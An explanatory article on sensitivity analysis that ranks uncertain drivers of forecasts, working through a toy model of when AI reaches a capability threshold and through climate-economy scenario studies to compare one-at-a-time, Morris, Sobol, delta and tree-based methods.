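# Sensitivity analysis of AI forecasts: which uncertain drivers matter most

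## What does it mean for one uncertain driver to dominate a forecast?

Sensitivity analysis studies how much of the uncertainty in a model's result comes from each uncertain input. It has its roots in the statistical design of experiments in the early twentieth century. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) dates its emergence as a field to the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became widely available for modeling. Its users now include hydrologists, nuclear engineers and epidemiologists.

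To forecast the year AI systems will automate coding, a forecaster has to assume how fast computing power will grow, how fast software will improve, and how capable a system must be to do the work. All three are uncertain, so the year is too. A sensitivity analysis ranks these assumptions by how much each contributes to the uncertainty about the year.

In its barest form a forecast model is a function:

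Y = f(X1, X2, ..., Xk)

Y is the outcome (or output) that the model forecasts. Each X is a driver (or input), an uncertain quantity that goes into the forecast, such as the yearly growth of the computing power used for training. The function f stands for all the equations that connect the drivers to the outcome, which may be one line of arithmetic or a very large computer program. Besides numbers, Razavi and colleagues count starting conditions, constraints and the choice between rival model structures as inputs.

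Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the outcome spreads when the drivers vary over their plausible ranges. Analysts usually do this with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each driver a probability distribution, draw a random value from each, run the model, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of outcomes. Sensitivity analysis then divides the spread among the drivers, and a typical result is that one driver alone accounts for, say, 70% of the uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues recommend this order in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, because analysts have to estimate the uncertainty before they can divide it.

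They also complain that modelers confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis. In economics and finance, "sensitivity analysis" commonly means checking whether a result holds up under different modeling choices, which is uncertainty analysis in the terms used here. They suspect the influence of a 1985 paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer, "Sensitivity analysis would help". So a chart of arrival dates under a dozen different assumptions may be labeled "sensitivity analysis" without showing which assumption is responsible for the spread.

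A sensitivity analysis covers only the drivers that the analyst chose to vary. Building a model takes many decisions, and Saltelli and colleagues stress that the uncertainty in the decisions held fixed stays unexplored. A fixed input shows no influence on the forecast, however much it matters in the world. For example, if an AI forecast assumes an uninterrupted supply of chips, chip supply will never appear among its main uncertainties.

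### Integrated assessment models and scenarios

Climate economists face this problem in much larger models. An integrated assessment model joins several systems, such as technology, the economy and the climate, in one set of equations. The most popular is DICE, which William Nordhaus introduced in 1992 and has revised several times since. Cai (2025) describes it in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. An economy produces goods from capital and labor. Production emits carbon, the carbon builds up in the air and the oceans, the planet warms, and the warming destroys a fraction of what the economy produces. The model finds the path of consumption and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare over time. Its best-known output is the social cost of carbon, the present value of future damage from one additional unit of emissions.

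Some of the uncertainty in such a model is about single numbers. For example, nobody knows the true value of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon in the atmosphere. Cai gives the standard best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Other uncertainty, called structural uncertainty, is about the equations themselves. The 2023 version of DICE replaced the climate equations of the 2016 version, though both sets were serious attempts to describe the same climate.

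Other inputs are whole paths that the modeler has to supply from outside the model, such as world population or productivity over the coming decades. Modelers handle these with scenarios, which are coherent sets of assumptions under which a model runs, usually without probabilities attached. Climate work has five standard scenarios, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. They describe worlds of sustainable development, fossil-fueled development, regional rivalry, deep inequality, and a middle course between these extremes. Each has its own paths for population, productivity and the carbon intensity of output.

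Modelers run the model once for each of the five scenarios, rather than drawing these paths at random like the other inputs, partly because nobody has a defensible distribution to draw from. Cai notes that the future may fall outside the range of the historical data and may also look unlike any of the projections. Random draws would also produce inconsistent worlds, with the population of one scenario and the technology of another. Scenarios avoid both problems, but a driver may rank first in one scenario and third in the next, and without probabilities for the scenarios there is no obvious way to average the rankings.

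### The drivers of AI forecasts

AI forecasts rely on a few drivers. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system. Investment pays for the chips and electricity, and so limits how fast compute can grow. Software progress is improvement in the methods of training and running a system, which lets developers get the same performance from less compute. Many forecasts combine compute and software into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer who uses ten times the compute with software twice as efficient raises effective compute twentyfold.

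Unlike the other drivers, which are trends, the capability required for automation is a threshold for how good a system has to be before it can take over some kind of work. Forecasters may express it as an amount of effective compute or as a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

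Adoption speed is how quickly firms and households start using a capability once it exists. It may be irrelevant to a forecast of when a laboratory first reaches the capability but important to a forecast of wages. Whether a quantity is a driver also depends on the model. Compute growth is a driver in a model of AI capability, but it is the outcome in a model of how much companies will invest in chips.

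### A forecast small enough to check by hand

Three of these drivers are enough for a working forecast. Let G be the gap between the effective compute of today's best systems and the effective compute that some capability requires, counted in factors of ten. G = 4 then means 10,000 times today's level, and G = 8 means 100 million times. Let c be the yearly growth that comes from compute and s the yearly growth that comes from software, also in factors of ten. Effective compute is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the two growth rates simply add. Each year closes c + s of the gap, and the number of years to the capability is

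T = G / (c + s)

Suppose that G is 4 or 8, that c is 0.4 or 0.6, and that s is 0.2 or 0.6, with each value equally likely. In ordinary multiples, compute grows about 2.5-fold or 4-fold a year and software efficiency about 1.6-fold or 4-fold. Suppose too that the drivers are independent of one another, an assumption that nearly all applications make, as Razavi and colleagues point out, and that real inputs can violate. The numbers are illustrative, and T is not a prediction of anything. There are eight possible results:

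| Compute growth c | Software growth s | Years T if G = 4 | Years T if G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Running every combination like this is called full factorial sampling. Reed, Hadjimichael and colleagues explain in *Addressing Uncertainty in MultiSector Dynamics Research* why it is seldom practical for large models. Testing n values for each of k drivers takes n to the power k runs, which is 8 in this example but 1,024 for ten drivers with two values each. They also warn that reducing a quantity to its two extremes can bias its estimated importance when it can fall anywhere in between. The example avoids this bias only because, by assumption, each driver has just two possible values.

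The table is an uncertainty analysis. The wait ranges from 3.3 to 13.3 years, with a mean of 7.1, but nothing in the table yet shows which driver is most responsible for that range.

### What a ranking is for

"Which driver matters most?" has no single answer until someone states a purpose. Reed and colleagues describe the three most common ones.

Factor prioritization means finding the driver whose true value, if discovered, would shrink the spread of the outcome the most. That value is unknown beforehand, so the analyst averages the shrinkage over the values the driver might take. In the example, the full range is 10 years wide. If G turned out to be 4, the remaining range would be 3.3 years wide; if it turned out to be 8, the range would be 6.7 years wide. The average remaining range is 5.0 years, compared with 6.5 for software growth and 8.0 for compute growth. The gap is therefore the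 driver to study first. Ranking the drivers by their shares of variance, the more common measure, gives the same order.

Factor fixing means finding inputs that the analyst can freeze at a convenient value, which makes the model simpler and quicker to run. An input that ranks last can still matter too much to freeze. Compute growth ranks last here, yet setting it to 0.5 would narrow the range of T considerably, from 10 years to about 7.8. Reed and colleagues also caution that an input with little effect alone may matter in combination with others, so an analyst has to check its effect both alone and in combination before freezing it.

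In factor mapping, the analyst picks a range of outcomes and works backward to the inputs that produce it. In the example, a wait of more than nine years requires a large gap and slow software growth, whether compute growth is fast or slow. A wait of five years or less requires a small gap and at least one fast growth rate, so compute growth can decide whether the wait is that short. With G = 4 and slow software growth, faster compute growth cuts the wait from 6.7 years to 5.0. Someone preparing for an early arrival therefore has reason to watch different drivers from someone planning for a late one, even if they agree on the model and every number in it.

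All of these findings are primarily about a model. Reed and colleagues give the example of an energy demand model that might lead someone to conclude that population and temperature are the leading factors and changes in diet are inconsequential. That conclusion applies to the real region only if the people concerned consider the model faithful enough to it. Sometimes the analysis is useful because it shows that the model is not faithful enough. Saltelli and colleagues mention that when an outcome depends strongly on an input that everyone thought irrelevant, the cause may be a real feature of the system or a mistake in the code.

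### Strength and width

A driver's influence on the spread of a forecast depends on how strongly the outcome responds to it and how uncertain the driver is. Hamby's *A Review of Techniques for Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental Models* (1994) takes up an earlier distinction between "sensitive" inputs, which have a significant effect on the result, and "important" inputs, whose uncertainty contributes substantially to the uncertainty of the result. Every important input is sensitive, but a sensitive input that scientists have measured precisely is not important, because it adds little uncertainty to the result.

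A standard approximation puts the two sources in one line:

V(Y) ≈ Σ (∂Y/∂Xi)² · V(Xi)

Here V is variance, a measure of spread, and ∂Y/∂Xi is the slope, meaning how fast the outcome changes as driver i changes while the other drivers are held fixed. Each driver contributes its squared slope times its own variance, so a driver with zero slope or zero variance contributes nothing. Hamby notes that the formula treats the model as a straight line and is valid only for small uncertainties. It is therefore unsuitable for forecasts in which the answer may be 3 years or 13, but it does show that a driver's effect on the outcome and its uncertainty multiply.

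In the example, compute and software enter the formula only through their sum, so an extra 0.1 of yearly growth shortens the wait by the same amount whichever of them it comes from. But the range for software is 0.4 wide, and the range for compute is only 0.2. Starting from the slowest case, 13.3 years, switching to fast compute growth shortens the wait by 3.3 years, while switching to fast software growth shortens it by 5.3. Software ranks above compute only because people in this made-up world know less about it.

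If better measurement settled software growth at 0.4, the range of T would shrink to between 4 and 10 years and software would drop out of the ranking, even though it would still supply 40 to 50% of each year's progress. A sensitivity analysis of AI forecasts is easy to misread on this point. A low rank for compute growth would not show that compute is unimportant to AI, or that a policy to slow it would do nothing. With G at 6 and software growth at 0.4, cutting compute growth from 0.5 to 0.25 would lengthen the wait from 6.7 years to 9.2, whether or not compute growth had been uncertain beforehand.

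Drivers measured in different units can't be ranked by strength without also considering width. Around those same middle values, one more factor of ten in the gap adds 1.1 years, and 0.1 more yearly growth takes off about 0.7 years. These figures can't be usefully compared until someone states how many factors of ten, and how many tenths, are in doubt. Forecasters often choose those widths by judgment, and under the approximation above, doubling the width of one range quadruples that driver's contribution even if the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

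Rankings are still useful because very often only a small subset of the inputs has a significant influence on a given output. Razavi and colleagues call this the "sparsity of factors" principle. It is a rule of thumb, and a particular model may not follow it. Where it holds, the exact order of the inputs matters less than it might seem. Hamby reviewed more than a dozen techniques, each of which would produce a slightly different list, and he cared about which inputs consistently appear near the top.

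## How do the main methods turn model runs into a ranking?

The method that needs the fewest runs changes one driver at a time. The analyst first runs the model with every driver at a middle value. The analyst then runs it with one driver at its lowest value and again with that driver at its highest, keeping the others in the middle. The difference between those two results is the driver's swing. The analyst repeats these two runs for each driver, so k drivers take 2k + 1 runs in total. Analysts usually draw the swings as horizontal bars with the widest at the top, in what is called a tornado chart because of its shape.

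In the example T = G / (c + s), the middle values are a gap G of 6, compute growth c of 0.5 and software growth s of 0.4, which give a wait of 6.7 years. Raising the gap from 4 to 8 lengthens the wait from 4.4 to 8.9 years, a swing of 4.4 years. The swing is 3.1 years for software growth and 1.5 years for compute growth. So seven runs are enough to rank the gap first, software second and compute third.

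The order is right, but the chart badly understates the uncertainty. Its longest wait is 8.9 years, while the true maximum is 13.3, reached when the gap is large and both growth rates are slow. The chart misses this case because a one-at-a-time test never combines bad values. Even adding all three of the chart's delays to the 6.7-year baseline gives only 11.6 years (6.7 + 2.2 + 1.9 + 0.8). The remaining 1.7 years come from interaction, where the effect of changing several drivers together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here, a large gap adds more delay when growth is slow.

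Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof of how little such tests explore. If the possible combinations of three drivers form a cube, one-at-a-time runs reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so they all lie within the ball that just fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten drivers, the equivalent ball fills only about 0.25% of the space. The runs explore even less than this, because they lie on a few straight lines inside the ball. In the example, all eight possible results are corners, so the runs behind the tornado chart include none of them.

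Interaction can also hide a driver completely. A standard test case for these methods is the Ishigami function:

Y = sin(X1) + 7 sin²(X2) + 0.1 X3⁴ sin(X1)

Each driver varies between −π and π, so its middle value is zero. When X1 is zero, sin(X1) is also zero, so the last term vanishes whatever X3 is, and the swing of X3 is zero. But Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel (2018), in *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models*, attribute about a quarter of the function's variance to X1 and X3 acting together.

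One-at-a-time testing is safe when the model is known to be linear in every driver. Saltelli and colleagues offer several reasons why it remains popular for other models too. The result is easy to interpret because any change must come from the one driver that moved. Moving many drivers at once is also more likely to crash the model, although they count this as an advantage because it exposes errors in the code. Finally, an honest analysis may produce a wider range of outcomes than the client wants.

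### Elementary effects

The Morris method, published in 1991, still moves one driver per step but starts from many different places. The analyst rescales every driver to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into a few levels. From a random starting point, one driver moves by a fixed step Δ. A second driver then moves from the new point, and so on until each has moved once. This walk is a trajectory, and it gives one elementary effect for each driver:

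EEi = [f(X1, ..., Xi + Δ, ..., Xk) − f(X1, ..., Xk)] / Δ

With k drivers, a trajectory takes k + 1 runs, so r trajectories take r(k + 1) runs. Analysts often settle for 4 to 10 trajectories, which means 44 to 110 runs for ten drivers.

The analyst summarizes each driver's elementary effects with two numbers. The first, μ*, is the average of their absolute values and determines the ranking. Morris originally averaged the effects with their signs, but a driver that raises the outcome for some input values and lowers it for others could then have an average near zero, so later users switched to absolute values. The second, the standard deviation σ, shows how much a driver's effect depends on where the analyst measures it.

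If Δ spans the whole range, each step in the example runs along an edge of the cube of eight results, which has four edges for each driver. Averaging over those edges gives a μ* of 4.75 years for the gap (standard deviation 1.26), 3.25 years for software growth (1.34) and 1.75 years for compute growth (0.98). The effect of compute growth varies the most relative to its average. Speeding it up saves 3.3 years in the slowest case but only 0.7 years when the gap is small and software growth is already fast.

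A large σ may come from interaction with other drivers or from a curved response to this driver alone, and the method can't separate the two. On the Ishigami function, Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel found nearly the same σ for X2, which has only a curved effect, and X3, which interacts with another driver. Their μ* values also underestimated X1, which put the drivers in the wrong order. The method works best for screening, which means finding drivers with almost no influence and dropping them before an analysis that needs more model runs.

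### Dividing the variance

The most widely used expensive method is the variance decomposition that the mathematician Ilya Sobol set out in 1993. If the drivers are independent, the variance of the outcome splits into pieces:

V(Y) = Σ Vi + Σ Vij + ... + V12...k

Each Vi is the part due to one driver alone, each Vij is the extra part due to a pair acting together, and so on up to the interaction of all k drivers. Where drivers move together this clean split fails, and analysts may turn to Shapley effects instead. Dividing each piece by V(Y) gives the Sobol indices. The first-order index of driver i is

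Si = V[E(Y | Xi)] / V(Y)

Here E(Y | Xi) is the average outcome when Xi has a known value and the other drivers vary freely. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to their software package for this analysis, explain it with a scatterplot of the outcome against one driver. They cut the plot into narrow vertical strips and mark the average outcome in each. The more these averages vary between strips, the larger the driver's first-order index.

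In the example, the mean wait is 7.125 years and the variance is 9.58. When the gap G is 4, the average wait is 4.75 years, and when G is 8, it is 9.5. Both averages are 2.375 years from the overall mean, so their variance is 2.375², or 5.64. Dividing this by the total variance of 9.58 gives a first-order index of 0.589. The same calculation gives 0.276 for software growth, where the averages are 8.75 and 5.5 years, and 0.080 for compute growth, where they are 8.0 and 6.25. Learning the true gap would remove 59% of the variance on average, compared with 8% for learning the true growth of compute.

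The three indices add up to 0.944. Interaction supplies the remaining 5.6%, which the second-order indices divide among the pairs:

Sij = V[E(Y | Xi, Xj)] / V(Y) − Si − Sj

Knowing both the gap and software growth would explain 89.5% of the variance. Their separate effects account for 86.4%, and their interaction accounts for the other 3.1%. The interaction between software growth and compute adds 1.5%, the one between the gap and compute adds 0.9%, and the three-way interaction adds 0.2%. The four interactions total 5.6% when calculated from unrounded figures.

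With three drivers there are only seven pieces. With ten there are 1,023, of which 45 are pairs, and hardly anyone estimates them all. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli therefore proposed the total-order index in 1996. It collects every piece in which a driver takes part:

STi = E[V(Y | X~i)] / V(Y)

The symbol X~i means all drivers except i. The total-order index is the share of variance left, on average, when every other driver is known. For compute growth, G and s can be fixed in four ways, and switching compute growth between slow and fast then changes the wait by 1.7, 0.7, 3.3 or 1.3 years. The variance in each case is the square of half that difference, and these variances average 1.01. Dividing by the total variance, 9.58, gives an index of 0.105. The index is 0.323 for software growth and 0.630 for the gap. The three indices add up to more than one (1.06) because an interaction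 between two drivers counts toward both.

First-order indices are useful for deciding what to study first. A total-order index near zero justifies fixing a driver at a single value, but a low first-order index is not enough, because the driver can still affect the output through interactions with other drivers. For example, X3 in the Ishigami function has a first-order index of zero but a total-order index of about a quarter.

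Drivers are likely to interact strongly wherever technologies compete. *Application of a variance-based sensitivity analysis method* (Jadun, Vimmerstedt and colleagues, 2017) studies a model of three competing biofuel technologies. Its nine drivers are learning rates, one for each technology at each of three stages of development, and the outcome is total biofuel production in 2030. A technology that attracts early investment produces more, gets cheaper with experience, and then attracts more investment, so one technology tends to take over the market. The effect of a technology's learning rate on total production therefore depends on its rivals' learning rates. A first-order index can hide this dependence because it averages over the rivals' rates.

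### From random draws to indices

The example is small enough to calculate every average exactly. For most models, the analyst has to estimate the indices from a sample, usually with the Saltelli design. This design starts with two independent tables of random draws, A and B, each with N rows and one column per driver. For each driver i, the analyst builds a hybrid table ABi by copying A and replacing the column for driver i with the one from B.

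Suppose a row of A has a gap of 8 with slow growth of both kinds, which gives 13.3 years. The matching row of B has a gap of 4 with fast growth, which gives 3.3 years. The hybrid row for the gap has a gap of 4 with slow growth, which gives 6.7 years. The row from A and the hybrid row differ only in the gap, so the 6.7 years between them are due to the gap alone. Averaging the squares of such differences over all rows gives the total-order index:

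STi ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(ABi)]² / V(Y)

The 2 is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance. The hybrid row and the row from B share only the value of the gap. If their results tend to be high together and low together, only the gap can be responsible, and this gives the first-order index:

Si ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B) · [f(ABi) − f(A)] / V(Y)

The analyst runs the model on A, on B and on k hybrid tables, for a total of N(k + 2) runs. With N at 1,000, that is 5,000 runs for three drivers and 33,000 for 31. Estimating second-order indices requires another k tables, which raises the total to N(2k + 2) runs.

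Statisticians have proposed many variants of these formulas, and the choice affects the ranking when there are few runs. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas for the total-order index. Earlier comparisons had each used only a few test functions and sample sizes, so which formula performed best may have depended on those choices. Puy and colleagues instead drew the test conditions at random, with 3 to 100 drivers, 10 to 1,000 runs and a randomly assembled function each time. Michiel Jansen's formula, given above, was among the best at both ranking the drivers and estimating their index values. Several others did considerably worse.

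A newer approach uses one ordinary sample of runs instead of the hybrid tables. The analyst sorts the runs by the value of one driver and compares each outcome with its neighbor's. Neighbors have almost the same value of that driver and unrelated values of the others, so they replace the matched rows in Saltelli's design. The analyst can sort the same runs by another driver without running the model again. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a single sample of n runs therefore gives the first-order indices of all the drivers, however many there are. Total-order indices still take more work.

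### Comparing whole distributions

Variance is only one feature of a distribution. Razavi and colleagues describe a family of "moment-independent" measures, which compare the whole distribution of the outcome before and after a driver becomes known. The best known is the delta of Emanuele Borgonovo, published in 2007:

δi = ½ E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | Xi)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the probability density of the outcome and p(y | Xi) is its density once Xi is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Delta is 0 if learning the driver would not change the outcome's distribution and approaches 1 if it would move almost all the probability elsewhere. Delta needs no special sampling design, so an analyst can calculate it from the runs of an earlier uncertainty analysis.

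To apply delta to the example, sort the eight results into three groups: waits of five years or less, waits of more than five and up to eight, and longer ones. The groups hold three, three and two results. If G turns out to be 4, the split becomes three, one and none out of four. The probabilities 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 change to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Half the sum of the changes is 0.375, and a gap of 8 gives the same figure. The full comparison of methods looks like this:

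| Driver | One-at-a-time swing (years) | Morris μ* (years) | First-order index | Total-order index | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap G | 4.4 | 4.75 | 0.589 | 0.630 | 0.375 |
| Software growth s | 3.1 | 3.25 | 0.276 | 0.323 | 0.250 |
| Compute growth c | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.125 |

All five columns rank the drivers in the same order, but the sizes of the differences between drivers vary widely. The gap scores about three times as high as compute growth under Morris and more than seven times as high under the first-order index, mainly because variance squares the differences. So a claim that the top driver is "three times as important" as the next may not be comparable between forecasts that use different methods.

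A weakness of delta is that its scores depend on how the analyst turns a finite number of runs into a smooth curve or a set of groups. If each distinct wait in the example forms its own group, all three drivers score 0.375 and can't be ranked. This happens because delta ignores how far probability moves, so with very fine groups nearly every driver appears to change everything. Like a first-order index, delta also leaves out interactions, unless the analyst fixes several drivers at once.

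### Emulators and a test on a climate-economy model

T = G / (c + s) runs almost instantly, but a large simulation may take minutes or hours per run, making even 5,000 runs impractical. The usual solution is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. The analyst runs the slow model at perhaps a few hundred well-spread points, fits a flexible function to the results, and applies the sampling design to that function. Common choices are polynomials, Gaussian processes and collections of decision trees. A Gaussian process predicts the outcome at a new point from nearby runs and gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from those runs.

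An emulator's errors carry over into the ranking. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) compared a Gaussian process with boosted regression trees on the same model. The Gaussian process scored 0.92 for prediction and the trees 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Even with a score of 0.83, the trees produced Sobol indices that fell outside the Gaussian process's confidence intervals. An analyst should therefore report how well an emulator predicts runs that weren't used to fit it, and treat its ranking with caution if the score is mediocre.

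Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, at Delft University of Technology, tested how much of the Sobol ranking could be recovered by methods that need less computation. Their hardest case was CDICE, a version of the DICE climate-economy model that simulates a given policy instead of searching for the best one. They varied 31 inputs and ranked them by their effect on the present value of the cost of cutting emissions.

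Random forests and the less common Extra-Trees both rank drivers using many regression trees. A regression tree splits the runs into two groups at some value of one driver, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each group most alike, then keeps splitting each group the same way. A single tree is unstable, so the analyst averages about a hundred. A driver is more important the more its splits reduce the prediction error. Random forests fit each tree to a resampled set of runs, while Extra-Trees pick the split values at random. Both methods work on any ordinary sample of runs.

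The Sobol ranking needed more than 9 million runs to stabilize, which would take over a hundred days at one second per run. Without the second-order indices, the same base sample would have needed a little over half as many runs. The Extra-Trees ranking was mostly stable above 100,000 runs and came close to the relative sizes of the Sobol total-order indices. The Morris ranking needed about 150,000 runs, or roughly 4,700 trajectories, far more than the 4 to 10 that analysts often use. Even then, it differed from the Sobol ranking in several places, as did the random forest ranking.

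By a stricter test of convergence, the Morris method and both kinds of trees all needed about 150,000 runs on CDICE, so the advantage of Extra-Trees there was mainly accuracy. In a swine flu model with 19 inputs, Extra-Trees also converged in fewer runs. Their ranking was largely stable above 10,000 runs, while the Sobol ranking needed more than 150,000.

Tree scores can't be read directly as shares of variance, however, and they depend on the settings. If the analyst stops splitting too early, the trees exaggerate the strongest drivers, and the analyst may discard another driver that matters. Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel could check their settings against a known Sobol ranking. An analyst who uses trees because Sobol requires too much computation has no such check and must rely on the settings that worked in Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel's three cases.

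### Telling a real difference from sampling error

Any ranking from random draws depends partly on chance, and analysts commonly use the bootstrap to measure how much. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, recalculates the indices, and repeats this many times without running the model again. The standard deviation of the recalculated values is the standard error. *Global Sensitivity Analysis on Numerical Solver Parameters of Particle-In-Cell Models* (2020) gives the usual 95% interval as the estimated index plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

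Eight runs give the exact answer in this example, but it can still show how slowly sampling error shrinks. Suppose an analyst used Saltelli's design with N = 20, which takes 100 runs. Treating the variance as known, the 95% interval for the total-order index would be roughly 0.29 to 0.97 for the gap and 0.11 to 0.53 for software growth. These overlap heavily, so an unlucky sample could rank software growth first. With 500 runs, the intervals shrink to about 0.48 to 0.78 and 0.23 to 0.42, and the order is no longer in serious doubt. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

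If two intervals don't overlap, the order is fairly secure. In a study of pollution maps, *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) could confidently rank four influential inputs on this basis, but the order of the remaining inputs changed from one index to another. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. A better test is to take the difference between the two indices in each bootstrap sample and count how often its sign reverses, because both indices come from the same runs and their errors may partly cancel. *Test comparison for Sobol Indices over nested sets of variables* (2022) formally tests for a driver's influence by checking whether adding it to a set of drivers detectably raises the share of variance that the set explains.

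A confidence interval may not reveal every error caused by chance in sampling. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) describes a nuclear application with 14 inputs in which the first estimate of one input's index was badly wrong. The sampled values of a different, highly influential input happened to be strongly correlated across the two tables, which distorted the estimate. A second estimate with another formula showed that the input with the wrong index had little influence. Repeating the analysis with fresh draws is a sensible precaution before acting on a surprising result.

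Another check that takes little computation is to add a dummy driver that appears nowhere in the equations. Its true index is zero, so any other estimate is error, and real drivers that score no higher can't be distinguished from noise. Negative indices are also a sign of error, since a share of variance can't be negative. Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel got some negative pairwise (second-order) indices for CDICE even with 9 million runs. In their flu model, most of the pairwise indices were smaller than their own margins of error. Claims about which two drivers interact therefore need much more evidence than claims about which driver ranks first.

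More runs reduce only this kind of error. If the input ranges are badly chosen, a million draws will give a very precise but misleading ranking.

### When variance is a poor summary

Puy and colleagues note that variance may be a poor proxy for uncertainty when the outcome's distribution is highly skewed or has several peaks. Forecasts of arrival dates are often skewed because the wait can't be shorter than zero, but slow growth can lengthen it without limit.

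Suppose the example had a fourth driver, a permanent halt to AI development, with a 1% chance of happening, in which case the capability arrives "after 2100". To calculate a variance, the analyst has to replace "after 2100" with a number. If the number is 75 years, the halt gets a first-order index of 0.83, and the index of the gap falls from 0.59 to 0.10. If it is 200 years, the halt gets 0.97 and the gap about 0.015. A driver that makes no difference in 99 cases out of 100 now leads the ranking, and the size of its lead depends on an arbitrary choice of number. Leaving out the late runs doesn't solve the problem, because it makes whatever causes late arrival look unimportant.

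The true variance of T can be infinite. If total growth c + s follows a bell curve, for example, a few draws will fall very close to zero, and dividing by them produces enormous waits. A simulation will still report a finite variance, but that estimate jumps whenever a more extreme draw turns up, and the ranking may change with it. The same happens, less noticeably, with any long-tailed outcome when the sample is small.

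Taking logarithms often helps. The logarithm of T is log G minus log(c + s), so the gap no longer interacts with the other drivers. In the original three-driver example, the first-order indices become 0.64 for the gap, 0.28 for software and 0.07 for compute, and interaction drops from 5.6% of the variance to 0.4%. The ranking stays the same, and long waits have less weight. But the indices now reflect proportional changes in T, so going from 5 years to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, which may not suit the decision at hand. Taking logarithms also doesn't solve the problem of missing dates.

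Delta can handle such dates because "after 2100" can be its own group. In the example with a possible halt, delta is about 0.02 for the halt and about 0.37 for the gap, whatever number of years is assigned to the late group. This suits a planner who cares about the usual course of events, while one who fears the rare case may prefer the variance ranking, provided the number of years is defensible. A simpler option is to turn the forecast into a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the capability arrives within ten years, so that the late runs need no date.

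## How do climate-economy models rank drivers across many scenarios?

The methods described so far need a range or distribution for every driver, which climate scenarios don't supply. An analyst can still rank the drivers by replacing one driver's values in a scenario with its values from another.

### Swapping drivers between scenarios

Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, used six integrated assessment models to rank five drivers of the world's total CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry. They used three of the five pathways, SSP1 (sustainable development), SSP2 (the middle course) and SSP3 (regional rivalry). The drivers were population, income per person, the supply of fossil fuels, the development of low-carbon energy, and energy intensity, which is the energy an economy uses per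 unit of output. Each driver is a bundle of inputs. Population, for instance, includes a separate path for every region.

Call the starting scenario A and the other one B. The analyst runs the model with every driver at its A value, then changes only driver i to its B value. The difference between the two runs is the individual effect. Next the analyst runs the model with every driver at its B value, and once more with only driver i put back to A. The difference between these runs is the total effect, the effect of changing driver i when all the others have already changed:

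individual effect = f(i from B, the rest from A) − f(all from A)

total effect = f(all from B) − f(i from A, the rest from B)

The total effect minus the individual effect is the driver's interaction with all the other drivers together.

In the example T = G / (c + s), scenario A is the slowest case, at 13.3 years, and B is the fastest, at 3.3. Shrinking the gap saves 6.7 years if it is the first change made and 3.3 if it is the last. Faster software growth saves 5.3 years first and 1.7 last, and faster compute growth saves 3.3 and 0.7. The drivers rank in the same order either way. But the individual effects, from changing each driver first, add up to 15.3 years, and the total effects, from changing each one last, add up to 5.7, while the scenarios are 10 years apart. A total effect can be smaller than the individual effect because it includes interactions with their signs, so negative interactions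 reduce it. A total-order Sobol index can never be smaller than the first-order index.

Comparing SSP2 with SSP1 and with SSP3 takes 23 runs for five drivers, while running every combination of three values for each driver would take 243. One of the 23 is SSP2 itself. Each comparison then adds 11 runs, one with all five drivers changed, five with one driver changed and five with all but one changed. These runs show how much each driver interacts with the rest, but not which of the other drivers it interacts with.

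These are the median total effects across the models, as a percentage of SSP2 emissions, when there is no climate policy:

| Driver moved from SSP2 | To SSP1, 2010–2050 | To SSP1, 2050–2090 | To SSP3, 2010–2050 | To SSP3, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy intensity | −10 | −21 | +9 | +24 |
| Income per person | +5 | +12 | −9 | −44 |
| Fossil fuel supply | −2 | −5 | +4 | +17 |
| Low-carbon technology | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
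| Population | −1 | −5 | 0 | +1 |
| All five together | −12 | −27 | +13 | +10 |

Energy intensity and income are the top two drivers in every column, but they have opposite effects on emissions. People in SSP1 are richer than in SSP2, which raises emissions, and they use energy more efficiently, which lowers them. In the move to SSP3 before 2050, the two median effects are the same size and cancel. Comparing only the emissions of two scenarios can therefore make strong drivers look weak.

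Whether income or energy intensity ranks first depends on the comparison. Energy intensity has the larger median effect in the move to SSP1, while income has by far the larger one in the move to SSP3 after 2050. Effect sizes also vary between models. In the SSP3 comparison after 2050, the income effect ranges from 35% to 86% and the energy intensity effect from 4% to 44%.

The effect of one driver also depends on the others. In the median model, raising income alone from its SSP2 to its SSP1 level would add 8% to emissions by 2050, but it adds only 5% once the other drivers have changed, because extra income causes fewer emissions in a more efficient economy.

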